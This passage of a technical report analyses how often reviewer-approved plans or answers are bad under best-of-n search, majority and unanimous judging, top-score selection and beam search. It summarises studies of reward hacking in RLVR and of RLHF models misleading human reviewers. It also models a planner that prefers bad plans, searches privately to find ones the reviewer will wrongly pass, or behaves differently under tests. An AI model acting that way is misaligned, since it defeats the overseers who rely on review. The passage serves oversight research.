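They summarise those errors with Youden's index, τ − f. At a fixed approval rate, a lower index means higher sub-optimality, but we can't use the index to tell which threshold is safer. In the earlier table, the index falls from 0.55 to 0.09 as f drops from 10% to 1%, yet the bad share also falls, from 13% to 9.5%.

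First-approved selection exceeds the coverage limit whenever β is lower than the average number of attempts. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a method that stays within the limit by letting some rejected plans through at random. If the reviewer's threshold can be changed, this method lets through more bad plans than necessary. Suppose that half of the plans are good, β is 10 and the reviewer works at f = 1%, where one plan in 19 passes. With their method, 28% of the plans that go forward would be rejected ones, and 21% of all those going forward would be bad. If the reviewer lowered the threshold until one plan in ten passed, the average factor would also be 10, but only 9.8% would be bad. The random method suits reviewers that can only pass or fail a plan.

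### When a majority vote makes approvals worse

Adding judges can reduce mistakes. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a large enough majority is almost always right. But judges who see the same plan may all miss the same flaw, so their errors may not be independent.

Iyengar models this by giving each plan its own probability q of passing a single vote. Votes on the same plan are independent, and a majority of k judges decides, where k is odd. As k grows, nearly every plan with q above one half passes and nearly every plan with q below one half fails. Extra votes therefore make the verdict on each plan less random, but they also make a bad plan with q above one half more likely to pass.

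Suppose half of the plans are good and pass each vote with a probability of 0.9. Deceptive plans make up 30% of the bad ones and pass each vote with a probability of 0.6, while the other bad plans pass with a probability of 0.05. With a single vote, 19% of approved plans are bad. Requiring a majority of three votes lowers this to 17%, because the majority rejects most of the plain bad plans that one judge would have approved and approves some good plans that one judge would have rejected. With more votes, the bad share rises again and exceeds its one-vote level at 17 votes. It approaches 23% as the number of votes grows, because the pass rates of good and deceptive plans both approach 100%.

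The exact condition compares how much the extra votes raise each of the two pass rates. Let τₖ and fₖ be the true-positive and false-positive rates for a majority of k votes. The majority makes approvals less reliable than a single vote if and only if

fₖ / f₁ > τₖ / τ₁

In the example, going from one vote to an unlimited number multiplies the false-positive rate by 1.40 and the true-positive rate by 1.11, so a larger share of approved plans is bad. Iyengar states the condition for very large numbers of attempts because he counts a task with no approved plan as a failure. The selected-plan error excludes cases with no approved plan, so for first-approved selection on a single task, the condition applies at any search width.

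The bad share of approved answers can fall even when the false-positive rate rises. In another example from Iyengar, 40% of answers are good, and each good answer passes a single vote with probability 0.6. Most wrong answers pass with probability 0.75, and the rest with probability 0.05. Unlimited voting raises the false-positive rate from 47% to 60%, but it also raises the true-positive rate from 60% to 100%, so the bad share falls from 54% to 47%.

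Iyengar then checked the condition using real verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Each vote came from a judge picked at random. The questions came from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Change from one vote to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of wrong answers, pooled | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Approval of correct answers, pooled | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
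| Average good share among approvals, per task | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH-500, the extra votes met the condition for harm. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, each approving 51% of wrong answers (the observed average), only about 15% would have fooled that many. Nine votes made approvals less reliable on 61% of the tasks, but the average over tasks barely changed, so the main problem with the extra judges on this set was that they didn't help.

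On GPQA the judges' mistakes were less alike, and nine votes made approvals more reliable on 86% of the tasks. The share of questions for which a correct answer went forward rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A user could learn from a small labelled sample which of the two benchmarks would benefit, but could not have guessed it from their names.

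Such a sample has to keep the tasks separate. Iyengar predicted the gain on GPQA with 64 candidates from error rates averaged over all tasks and got 10 percentage points, about twice the actual gain of 4.8. The forecast was too high because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, which the averages didn't reflect. A forecast from the measured verdicts for each task was 4.6 points.

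Extra votes also leave the planner fewer resources for generating plans. Iyengar compared fixed policies under a budget that counted one vote the same as one answer. Nine votes on every answer were too many, even on GPQA, where more judges helped. Always using nine votes gave a success rate 1.7 points below the best choice in hindsight on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA, compared with 0.1 and 2.6 points below for a single vote.

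### Requiring every judge to agree

A majority rule requires just over half the votes, however many judges there are. A panel can also treat the share of favourable votes as a score and raise the threshold to unanimity. In the example with deceptive plans, unanimity works much better than a majority because a good plan is more likely than a deceptive one to win each vote (0.9 against 0.6), and this difference compounds with every vote.

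With the other assumptions unchanged, the last column of the table shows the results if 1% of the bad plans pass every vote, perhaps because they exploit a blind spot that all the judges share, and 29% rather than 30% pass with a probability of 0.6.

| Votes | Bad share, majority | Bad share, unanimity | Bad share, unanimity with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 17% | 8% | 9% |
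| 9 | 18% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 17 | 19% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 51 | 22% | practically 0 | 68% |

If judges share no blind spot, fewer than 1% of the plans that a unanimous panel of nine approves are bad, although the panel also rejects 61% of good plans. If they do share one, the bad share of approved plans falls to 3% with nine judges and then rises, because each additional judge rejects a tenth of the remaining good plans but none of the bad plans that fool every judge. With 51 judges, 0.5% of good plans pass, compared with 1% of bad ones, so an approved plan is more likely to be bad than an unreviewed one.

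## Taking the approved plan with the highest score

A reviewer who gives scores can send forward the approved plan with the highest score. In a wide search, the approval threshold then hardly matters, because the highest-scoring plan almost always passes it. The selected-plan error depends on the share of bad plans among those with the very highest scores, which can be much higher or lower than the share among all approved plans.

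### The limit at the top of the score range

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a reviewer with a limited set of possible scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10. Let bₛ be the bad share among plans that score exactly s. Let Rₛ be the share of plans that score s or less, and let R₋ₛ be the share that score less than s. The winner's score is s if no plan scores above s and at least one scores exactly s, which has probability Rₛⁿ − R₋ₛⁿ. If the planner breaks ties at random, that winner is bad with probability bₛ, so

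top-pick error = Σ bₛ · (Rₛⁿ − R₋ₛⁿ)

As n grows, every term goes to zero except the one for the highest score that any plan gets, so the error tends to the bad share at that score. An approval threshold doesn't change this limit as long as the highest score passes it. For continuous scores, Iyengar proves the same result if the bad share converges as the score approaches its upper end. If the bad share doesn't converge, the error may have no limit.

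The proof assumes that the plans for a task are independent draws. Over many tasks, the limit is the average of the limits for each task. Making a threshold ever stricter leads to the same limit, and the slope of the ROC curve at the origin determines it. People choose how strict a threshold is, but selecting the top-scoring plan becomes stricter with every plan the planner adds.

A trial shows the limit only if it searches enough plans. If a share r of plans gets the highest score, a search through 1/r plans finds at least one of them about 63% of the time (own calculation, like all figures in this section not credited to a source). A much narrower search rarely finds one, so nearly all its outcomes depend on plans with lower scores.

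### A rare output with the highest score

The three-output example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates this. In that paper, an output's acceptability is the probability that it is acceptable, so the chance that a plan is bad is one minus its acceptability.

| Output | Share of draws | Score | Chance of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 10% |
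| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 40% |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 60% |

The third output wins if the planner draws it at least once, and the second wins only if all n draws produce it. The top-pick error is therefore 0.6 − 0.5 · 0.98ⁿ + 0.3 · 0.49ⁿ. The next table compares this error with those of two methods that use an approval threshold of 0.6, which only the first and third outputs pass.

| Plans searched (n) | Top pick, no threshold | Top pick, given that it passes 0.6 | First plan that passes 0.6 |
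|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 19% | 19% | 12% |
| 100 | 53% | 53% | 12% |
| no limit | 60% | 60% | 12% |

Without a threshold, the error is lowest at n = 4, and from n = 19 the top pick is more likely to be bad than a single unreviewed draw. The early improvement comes from avoiding the second output. A threshold of 0.6 already rejects that output, so there is no early improvement, and the selected-plan error rises from the second draw onwards.

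On ordinary draws, the score correlates with acceptability at 0.88, and the third output scores only 0.02 higher than the first. Taking the highest score ignores the size of that margin. The paper applies the example to training with human feedback, which weights outputs by an exponential function of their scores. Average acceptability also falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 there, but a margin of 0.02 has a large effect only when training optimizes very strongly for the score.

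If the third output were much rarer, the problem would appear at a larger n but end up just as bad. With a probability of one in 100,000, the error would be 10% at n = 100, still under 11% at n = 1,000, 15% at n = 10,000 and 42% at n = 100,000. Someone who tested the reviewer with up to a thousand plans per task would see an almost flat curve.

### When the top scores are reliable

The highest-scoring plans can also be better than the average approved plan. Iyengar tested this with the Weaver score, which combines the verdicts of many imperfect verifiers. With 4 to 64 candidates per question, the highest-scoring answer was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 questions, while answers selected by the language-model judges were correct on about 81%. But on GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was correct on only about 43% of questions, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge verdict per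 answer.

Iyengar again counts a question with no approved answer as a failure, so the share of the judges' approved answers that were correct is at least as high as the reported figures. Among approved answers, the disadvantage of top-score selection on GPQA may therefore be larger than a few points, and its advantage on MATH-500 may be smaller.

Iyengar's results for the coding agent have the same problem. When the agent had two or more patches per issue, submitting the one with the highest score resolved more issues than applying any of the thresholds tested. Some of that advantage may come from always having a patch to submit.

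The error of top-score selection is also hard to forecast from a small trial. Iyengar used a few patches per issue to predict the success rate for searches of up to 16 patches. The forecast was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, twice the error of a simple power-law curve. When he replaced the observed upper tail of the scores with that of a normal distribution, an overestimate of 5 points became an underestimate of 7. The trial contained too few very high scores to show which tail was right.

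### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada explain how the error can fall and then rise. They study problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one.

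In a small search, the result depends mostly on how the scores of typical correct and incorrect answers compare. Let p be the probability that a single draw is correct, and w the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two draws, the pick is correct if both answers are correct, or if only one is correct and it outscores the other. This has probability p² + 2p(1−p)w, which exceeds p by p(1−p)(2w − 1). A second draw therefore helps if w is above one half and does harm if w is below it.

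In a large search, only the extreme scores of each group matter. The combination gives four patterns, and if the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the means (μc for correct, μw for incorrect) and standard deviations (σc and σw) determine which one applies:

| Usually wins with one answer of each kind | Wins in a very wide search | Top-pick error as n grows | Condition for normal scores |
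|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | falls | μc > μw, σc > σw |
| incorrect | correct | rises, then falls | μc < μw, σc > σw |
| correct | incorrect | falls, then rises | μc > μw, σc < σw |
| incorrect | incorrect | rises | μc < μw, σc < σw |

If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean wins at every n. For other distributions, these patterns are only typical. The first two columns determine how the error starts and where it ends, but the error could change direction several times in between.

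The error ends at either 0% or 100% in all four patterns, but it ended at 60% in the three-output example. Yano and colleagues also prove that the limit can lie between 0% and 100%. They expect this to be very rare in practice, because when scores are normally distributed, it happens only if both groups have exactly the same distribution. An intermediate limit is much more likely with whole-number scores, because correct and incorrect answers can share the top score.

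### When the incorrect answers catch up

The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The mean adds a fixed amount, while the standard deviation multiplies a term that keeps growing. Correct answers can therefore start ahead because of their higher mean and still lose to incorrect answers that are more spread out. Yano and colleagues set the two maxima equal, ignoring the difference in the number of correct and incorrect answers, and solve for n:

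n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means are 1 apart and σc is 1, the crossover n* is about 7 when σw is 1.5, about 260 when it is 1.3 and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of σw can therefore change the predicted crossover about a thousandfold.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact best search width. With half of the answers correct and σw = 1.5, the top-pick error falls from 50% at n = 1 to a minimum of 35% at about n = 5, then rises to 37% at n = 10, about 55% at n = 100 and about 79% at n = 1,000. So n* = 7 is close to the best width in this example, but the error doesn't exceed 50% until n is about 65.

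The error rises because the highest scores are no longer the most reliable. With μc = 1 and μw = 0, the share of incorrect answers is lowest at a score of 1.8, at 31%, and rises to 40% at a score of 3, 63% at 4 and 88% at 5. Taking the first answer that scores at least 1 gives an error of 34% at every n, slightly lower than top-score selection achieves at any n.

If all correct answers have one true value and all incorrect answers have another, independent normal noise gives both groups' scores the same spread, so it can't cause this reversal.

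Even when the highest-scoring answer is almost certain to be correct for large enough n, the error can fall slowly as n grows. A perfect selector fails only if all n answers are incorrect, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with n. When scores are normally distributed, Yano and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n raised to the power 1 − (σc/σw)², apart from factors that change more slowly. If the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation 20% larger than the incorrect answers', a search ten times as wide cuts the error by a factor of only about 2.75.

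### Scores from six reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on a public collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. The collection has a pool of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers simulated searches of different widths by drawing from each pool 1,000 times.

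The reported means and variances cover each reward model's scores in three settings: GSM8K and MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and MATH with Pythia-12B. Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in all 18 combinations of reward model and setting, and incorrect answers had the higher variance in 16. Across individual problems, 71% met both conditions for an error that falls and then rises.

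However, for the four reward models with detailed results, accuracy over all problems was still rising in the widest searches. With the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. One reason may be that many crossovers lie beyond this range. Putting the average figures for MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the formula gives an n* of about 4 for one reward model, 70 for another and 25,000 for a third.

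A larger variance also doesn't always mean more very high scores. In most of the 18 cases, the incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side. Very low scores increase the variance, but the search never selects those answers. The normal distribution often fit poorly. For one Skywork model on MATH with Pythia-12B, it passed a goodness-of-fit test for the incorrect answers on only 9% of problems, while a skewed version passed on 41%. The figure of 71% may therefore overstate how often the error eventually rises.

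The paper also reports cases of reward hacking separately, using the term for accuracy that rises and then falls. In these cases, accuracy with the smallest Skywork model fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% at n = 8,192, so the top-pick error rose from 84% to 96%. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy fell from 19.0% to 5.7%. If the researchers selected these cases because their accuracy declined, the results show how large the decline can be but not how common it is.

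### Stopping the search early

Nobody knows during a search which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues estimate n* from the scores alone. Their rule starts once the planner has generated 32 answers. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other group is more spread out and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers so far, the search stops and the planner submits its highest-scoring answer.

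With the smallest Skywork model and a planned search of 8,192 answers, the rule saved 28% of the compute and left overall accuracy at 37.3%. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%. But stopping every search at 32 answers would have raised accuracy in those cases to 15.8%, so the rule often stopped too late or not at all.

The rule also assumes that the scores form two roughly normal groups and that the correct answers are in the group with the higher mean. On 11% of the problems, the incorrect answers had the higher mean. This does harm mainly if the correct answers are also more spread out, because a wider search would then have found them. Both were true on only 1.4% of the problems, or 0.4% if the rule required the means to be at least 1 apart. That stricter rule would still cover 57% of the problems, down from 71%.

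The same assumption could fail completely on a task the planner can't do. If every answer is incorrect, the mixture can still split the scores into two groups, and the rule would treat the higher group as correct.

### Selecting the top scores at every step

Some planners select by highest score many times within a single solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies beam search, which builds solutions one step at a time. At each step, the planner generates K partial solutions, a verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b with the highest scores. The planner then extends each in K/b ways.

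Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. Outcome verifiers estimated the probability that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and process verifiers estimated whether each step was correct. Yu and colleagues compared a search that kept b paths with b independent attempts at the whole problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the resulting solutions was correct.

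The search started well ahead but gained less than independent attempts from each increase in b. On GSM8K, the search with the process verifier led by more than 20 percentage points with one path, but was behind at 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent attempts overtook the search with the outcome verifier at 4 paths and led by about 20 points at 32. The search fell behind even though it generated about eight candidates at every step for each path it kept.

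The table shows the search's lead on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage. In the last column, the training data contained no problems from the hardest level.

| Verifier and number of paths | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome verifier, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
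| Process verifier, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process verifier, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Yu and colleagues then examined why searches failed. They counted a partial solution as valid if the model could complete it correctly in at least one of 4 attempts for GSM8K or 16 for MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome verifier, the planner had generated valid partial solutions, but the verifier ranked all of them too low for the search to keep. In the rest, the planner had generated no valid partial solution at some step.

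The experiments that came closest to a pure increase in search width kept b at 8 and raised only K, the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. Yu and colleagues also examined the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the rate at which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, stayed the same or fell, because the highest-scoring incorrect candidates filled the places.

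Small errors at each step can add up over a long solution. If each selection keeps a valid path 95% of the time, independently of the others, a valid path survives ten steps 60% of the time and thirty steps 21% of the time.

Coverage differs from the selected-plan error because one of the b solutions still has to be chosen after the search. But if the search has discarded every valid path, all the solutions it returns are wrong, so approving any of them is an error. The share of problems on which a correct solution is selected therefore can't exceed the coverage. Yu and colleagues didn't test larger verifiers or more training data, either of which might reduce the failures.

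They did find that relying less on the exact ranking helped. Instead of always keeping the highest scores, they selected candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive. This raised the share of selection steps that kept a valid path by at most 2 percentage points on GSM8K, 3 to 6 on MATH, and 5 to 12 on difficulty levels missing from the training data. On those missing levels, a nearly uniform random choice did better than one that followed the verifier's scores closely.

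## A planner that selects by its own goal or is trained on approvals

So far, either chance or the reviewer's score has decided which approved plan goes forward. The planner may instead choose by its own goal. A coding agent might submit whichever passing patch took the least work, and an agent that proposes budgets might choose the approved budget that leaves it the most to spend. The reviewer then only determines which plans are eligible, and the error rate depends on how the planner's goal relates to true value among those plans.

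### One reviewer and four planners

Suppose the reviewer from the first section, who approves 80% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, checks a planner whose plans are good 90% of the time. The probability that a single candidate is both bad and approved is then r = f(1−p) = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. Figures in this section that aren't credited to a source are this report's own arithmetic.

If the planner's goal is unrelated to true value, the approved plan it picks is as likely to be bad as a random one. The selected-plan error is then 0.7% at every n, the same as the share of approved plans that are bad.

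A planner that prefers bad plans and can recognise them picks one whenever at least one passes. If s is the share of all plans that the reviewer approves (72.5% here), the error is

selected-plan error = (1 − (1−r)ⁿ) / (1 − (1−s)ⁿ)

The denominator is the chance that at least one plan in the batch passes, which is practically 1 from n = 10 onwards. The error therefore approaches the chance that at least one bad plan passes.

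Many goals lie between these two. Suppose a planner always chooses the cheapest approved plan. Out of 10,000 plans, 7,200 good ones and 50 bad ones pass. Half of the bad ones are very cheap because they skip a necessary step, while only 1% of the good ones, 72 plans, cost as little. If the planner chooses at random among equally cheap plans, the error rises towards 25/97, or 26%. The planner selects only for low cost, but bad plans are much more common among the cheapest approved plans than among all approved plans.

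| Plans searched (n) | Goal unrelated to true value | Prefers the cheapest plan | Prefers bad plans and recognises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 16% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 26% | 99% |

At n = 1, all three planners have the same error because each has only one candidate plan, so a trial with one plan per task can't show a difference between them. With 139 or more candidates, the planner in the last column carries out a bad plan more often than a good one.

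In general, as the search widens, the chance that the chosen plan is bad approaches the share of bad plans at the top of the planner's own ranking of approved plans. For top-score selection, this chance approached the share of bad plans among those the reviewer scored highest. A planner with a suitable goal can therefore be safer than the reviewer alone. If it recognises and avoids bad plans, it carries out a bad one only when no good plan passes. At n = 10, that happens about once in two million tasks.

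To estimate the limit for a real planner, an analyst needs to know how it ranks plans. With a pool of approved plans, each labelled good or bad, the analyst can sort them by the planner's criterion and apply the same counting formula as for reviewer scores. If the planner does not disclose its criterion or reports it inaccurately, the analyst can only observe which plans it picks, and has to do so at a search width close to the one it will use.

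### A limit that holds for any selection rule

The limit on bad approvals for planners that take the first program to pass doesn't depend on the planner's goal. Whatever the planner prefers, a bad plan can go forward only if at least one candidate is both bad and approved. So for any selection rule,

P(a bad plan goes forward) ≤ n · r = n · f · (1−p)

The bound is close to exact when n is small. At n = 10 the bound is 5%, and a planner that deliberately picks the worst approved plan reaches 4.9%. At n = 100 the bound is 50% and the planner reaches 39%. From n = 200 onward, the bound is uninformative.

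If r varies from task to task, the bound still holds, and the average of r gives the limit on the share of all tasks where a bad plan goes forward. The candidates don't need to be independent, but each must have at most probability r of being bad and approved. A planner that revises its plan after reading the reasons for a rejection may break this condition, because its later candidates can be better at fooling the reviewer than its first.

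The limit applies to all tasks, including those where no plan is approved. The error rate can be much higher among the tasks where one is. Suppose a reviewer approves one in 10,000 bad plans but only one in 100,000 good plans. If a tenth of the plans are bad, a search through a thousand candidates finds an approved bad plan on 1% of tasks and an approved good one on 0.9%. A planner that prefers bad plans then carries one out on only 1% of all tasks, but on about half of the tasks where it acts.

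Making review stricter by rejecting half of all plans at random doesn't change how often the first approved plan is bad, because it halves both f and τ. But if the planner looks for bad plans to carry out and can't resubmit rejected ones, the random rejection halves r, which has about the same effect as halving the search width.

The n in the bound counts every candidate the planner considers, even if the reviewer never sees most of them. A planner that can predict the reviewer's verdicts can search a thousand candidates privately and submit only a bad one that it expects to pass. The reviewer sees only one plan, but the risk of approving a bad one is the risk at n = 1,000. Limiting the number of submissions doesn't limit this kind of search.

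### The size of audit that a guarantee needs

Suppose people want to be sure that a bad plan goes forward on at most 1% of tasks, whatever the planner's goal. With a thousand candidates per task, of which 10% are bad, f may be at most

f = 0.01 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The example reviewer's rate of 5% is 500 times too high.

By the 3/N rule of thumb, supporting such a low rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent bad plans with no false approvals. If one is falsely approved, it takes about 47,000.

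The size of the test grows in proportion to the search:

| Plans searched (n) | Highest acceptable f | Bad test plans needed, none approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 10 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A reviewer who barely meets the requirement will nearly always fail the test. To pass three times in four, a reviewer needs a true rate of about 0.001%, a tenth of the rate the guarantee allows.

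The test plans also have to resemble the bad plans that the planner will generate. Testing 30,000 variations on a hundred known flaws provides little information about a new kind of flaw. If the testers sample from the planner, they need about 300,000 plans to obtain 30,000 bad ones. They can skip the plans that the reviewer rejects, but if the reviewer approves about 72% of all plans, they still have to check about 216,000 by a more reliable method. If the planner behaved differently during tests, the result would be invalid at any sample size.

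### Why training on approvals changes the error rates

All these calculations keep p, τ and f fixed while n grows. This is reasonable when a planner only generates more plans from the same distribution, but not when developers train it on the reviewer's verdicts, because training changes which plans it generates.

Suppose developers train the example planner to imitate its own approved plans, and the reviewer always gives the same plan the same verdict. If the imitation is perfect, the planner generates 720 good plans for every 5 bad ones, and the reviewer approves all of them. The false-positive rate f has risen from 5% to 100%, although the reviewer's standards have not changed. This happens because f is an average over the bad plans this planner generates, and training has removed the ones the reviewer used to catch.

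The bad share among approvals stays at 0.7% in this idealised case. But r rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, so a planner that prefers bad plans finds at least one approved bad plan in a batch of 100 about 50% of the time, up from 39%. An audit using bad plans collected before training would still show a false-positive rate of 5%.

Reinforcement learning can change the proportions of good and bad plans among those approved. It adjusts the planner's parameters to make approval more likely, and this may raise the probability of approved bad plans more than that of approved good ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

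### When approval and the bad share rise together

Moya and colleagues sort answers into three groups: correct ones (G), wrong ones that the check accepts (H, for "hacks"), and rejected ones (N). They assume that the check never rejects a correct answer. If A is the approval rate and q is the bad share, meaning the fraction of approved answers that are hacks, the planner is correct with probability A(1−q).

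In their model, training follows the exact gradient of the approval rate in very small steps, so A can only rise. Nothing similar holds for q. If A rises from 70% to 80% and q from 20% to 25%, the planner still improves, from 56% correct to 60%. If q rises to 35%, only 52% of its answers are correct. Correctness falls whenever

A · (rate of change of q) > (1−q) · (rate of change of A)

To find out when q rises, they compare directions of change in the planner's parameters. Let s_G be the gradient of the log-probability of correct answers, which points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and define s_H and s_N in the same way for the other groups. As long as all three groups have some probability, the bad share rises if and only if

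(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, which the paper calls leakage, is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. This could happen if learning the required format helped a planner solve the problem but helped it copy a misleading hint even more. The second term is never negative, though strong negative leakage can outweigh it. This term grows with q when the directions stay the same, because exploits that are already common earn much of the reward and so have more influence on the next update.

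The simplest example has one correct answer and one exploit, each with its own parameter. Training then increases the exploit's share exactly when the exploit is already more common than the correct answer. An exploit share of 0.7% would shrink during training, and a share of 60% would grow.

Planners whose answers share parameters don't have this threshold at one half. Moya and colleagues simulated small planners that choose among fixed answers and begin with two-thirds of their answers approved. When 10% of the approved answers were exploits, correctness rose together with approval. At 30%, correctness first rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A small neural network that learned its own representation of the answers showed the same pattern.

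Moya and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on an artificial task. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a given rule, but the check covered only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake in the earlier pairs, so copying the hint passed the check. Before the reinforcement learning, they had trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that fail the check.

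| Share of test answers | Before reinforcement learning | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Exploits among approved answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |
| Wrong answers that pass, f (own arithmetic) | 56% | 99% |

The same changes occurred in all five training runs and with a second initial mixture. The model had already learned to copy hints, and more than half of its approved answers were exploits from the start. The experiment therefore shows how fast training can amplify an existing exploit, but not how often training produces new ones.

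After this training, a wider search does not fix the problem. If every task resembled the average, first-approved selection would have an error of about 98% at any n. The problem comes from the change in the planner, and would be just as serious if the planner generated only one plan.

### Checking approved answers during training

The developers could not have noticed this from the approval rate, which rose to almost 100%. Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record wouldn't have helped either. Suppose the same training run took place in two worlds, one where every approved answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The check approves the same answers in both, so the planner gets the same rewards and makes the same updates. Any alarm based only on the record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds. The proof no longer applies if someone can rule out one of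 the worlds because they know more about the task, for instance that copying the hint is always wrong.

To fix this, they check some of the approved answers by a reliable method during training. From the checked answers, they estimate the direction in which exploits become more likely and push the planner the other way. Before applying this correction, they remove the part that would affect the approval rate, so that probability moves from exploits to correct answers. When they checked a quarter of approved answers at random, about 72 per run, 95.2% of the final test answers were correct and 4.4% were exploits. A simpler version without the removal step ended with 96.1% correct.

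Seventy-two checks were therefore enough to redirect this model's training, where there was a single obvious exploit to remove, but are far too few to certify the result for a wide search. If each candidate has a 4.4% chance of being an approved exploit, a planner that prefers exploits will have at least one available 36% of the time at n = 10 and 99% of the time at n = 100.

The theory assumes exact gradients and a fixed check that never rejects a correct answer. If the check does reject some correct answers, the condition under which the bad share of approved answers rises still holds, but a fall in exploits no longer guarantees a rise in correctness.

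### Human reviewers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured people's false-positive rate in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a substitute for human approval, usually a model trained on people's judgements. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

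One task was to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each response. The other task was to write programs. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to read each program and run their own tests. A response counted as approved if the person judging it was more than 50% confident it was correct.

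| Task and training reward | f before training | f after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first test.

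Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong. This keeps the questions the same, but the Bayes formula requires an average over all of a planner's bad plans. If the share of answers that were correct and the share of correct answers that were approved had both stayed constant, the increase in f would have multiplied the odds that an approved answer is wrong by 1.5 to 1.6.

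Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce this increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, examined the code and re-ran part of the experiment. During training, the model saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer, so it had little chance to learn the right answers. The reward models didn't see the story at all and could judge only whether the model's arguments sounded convincing. In the re-run, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

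Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the stories as in the original set-up but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but the other changes must have helped stop accuracy from falling.

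They re-ran only this one of the three settings because they had limited computing resources, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the training set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has tested how much this matters. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was deliberately limited to reflect how people review answers in practice.

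Neither side disputes that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The human false-positive rates remain a valid record of how people judged those answers. They show that f can rise by about half when a planner earns approval for persuasive arguments and has little chance of being right. The corrected run suggests that a planner that can find the correct answer may earn approval more easily by giving it, so the rates are a poor guide to what training does in general.

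### Selection at every turn of an agent's work

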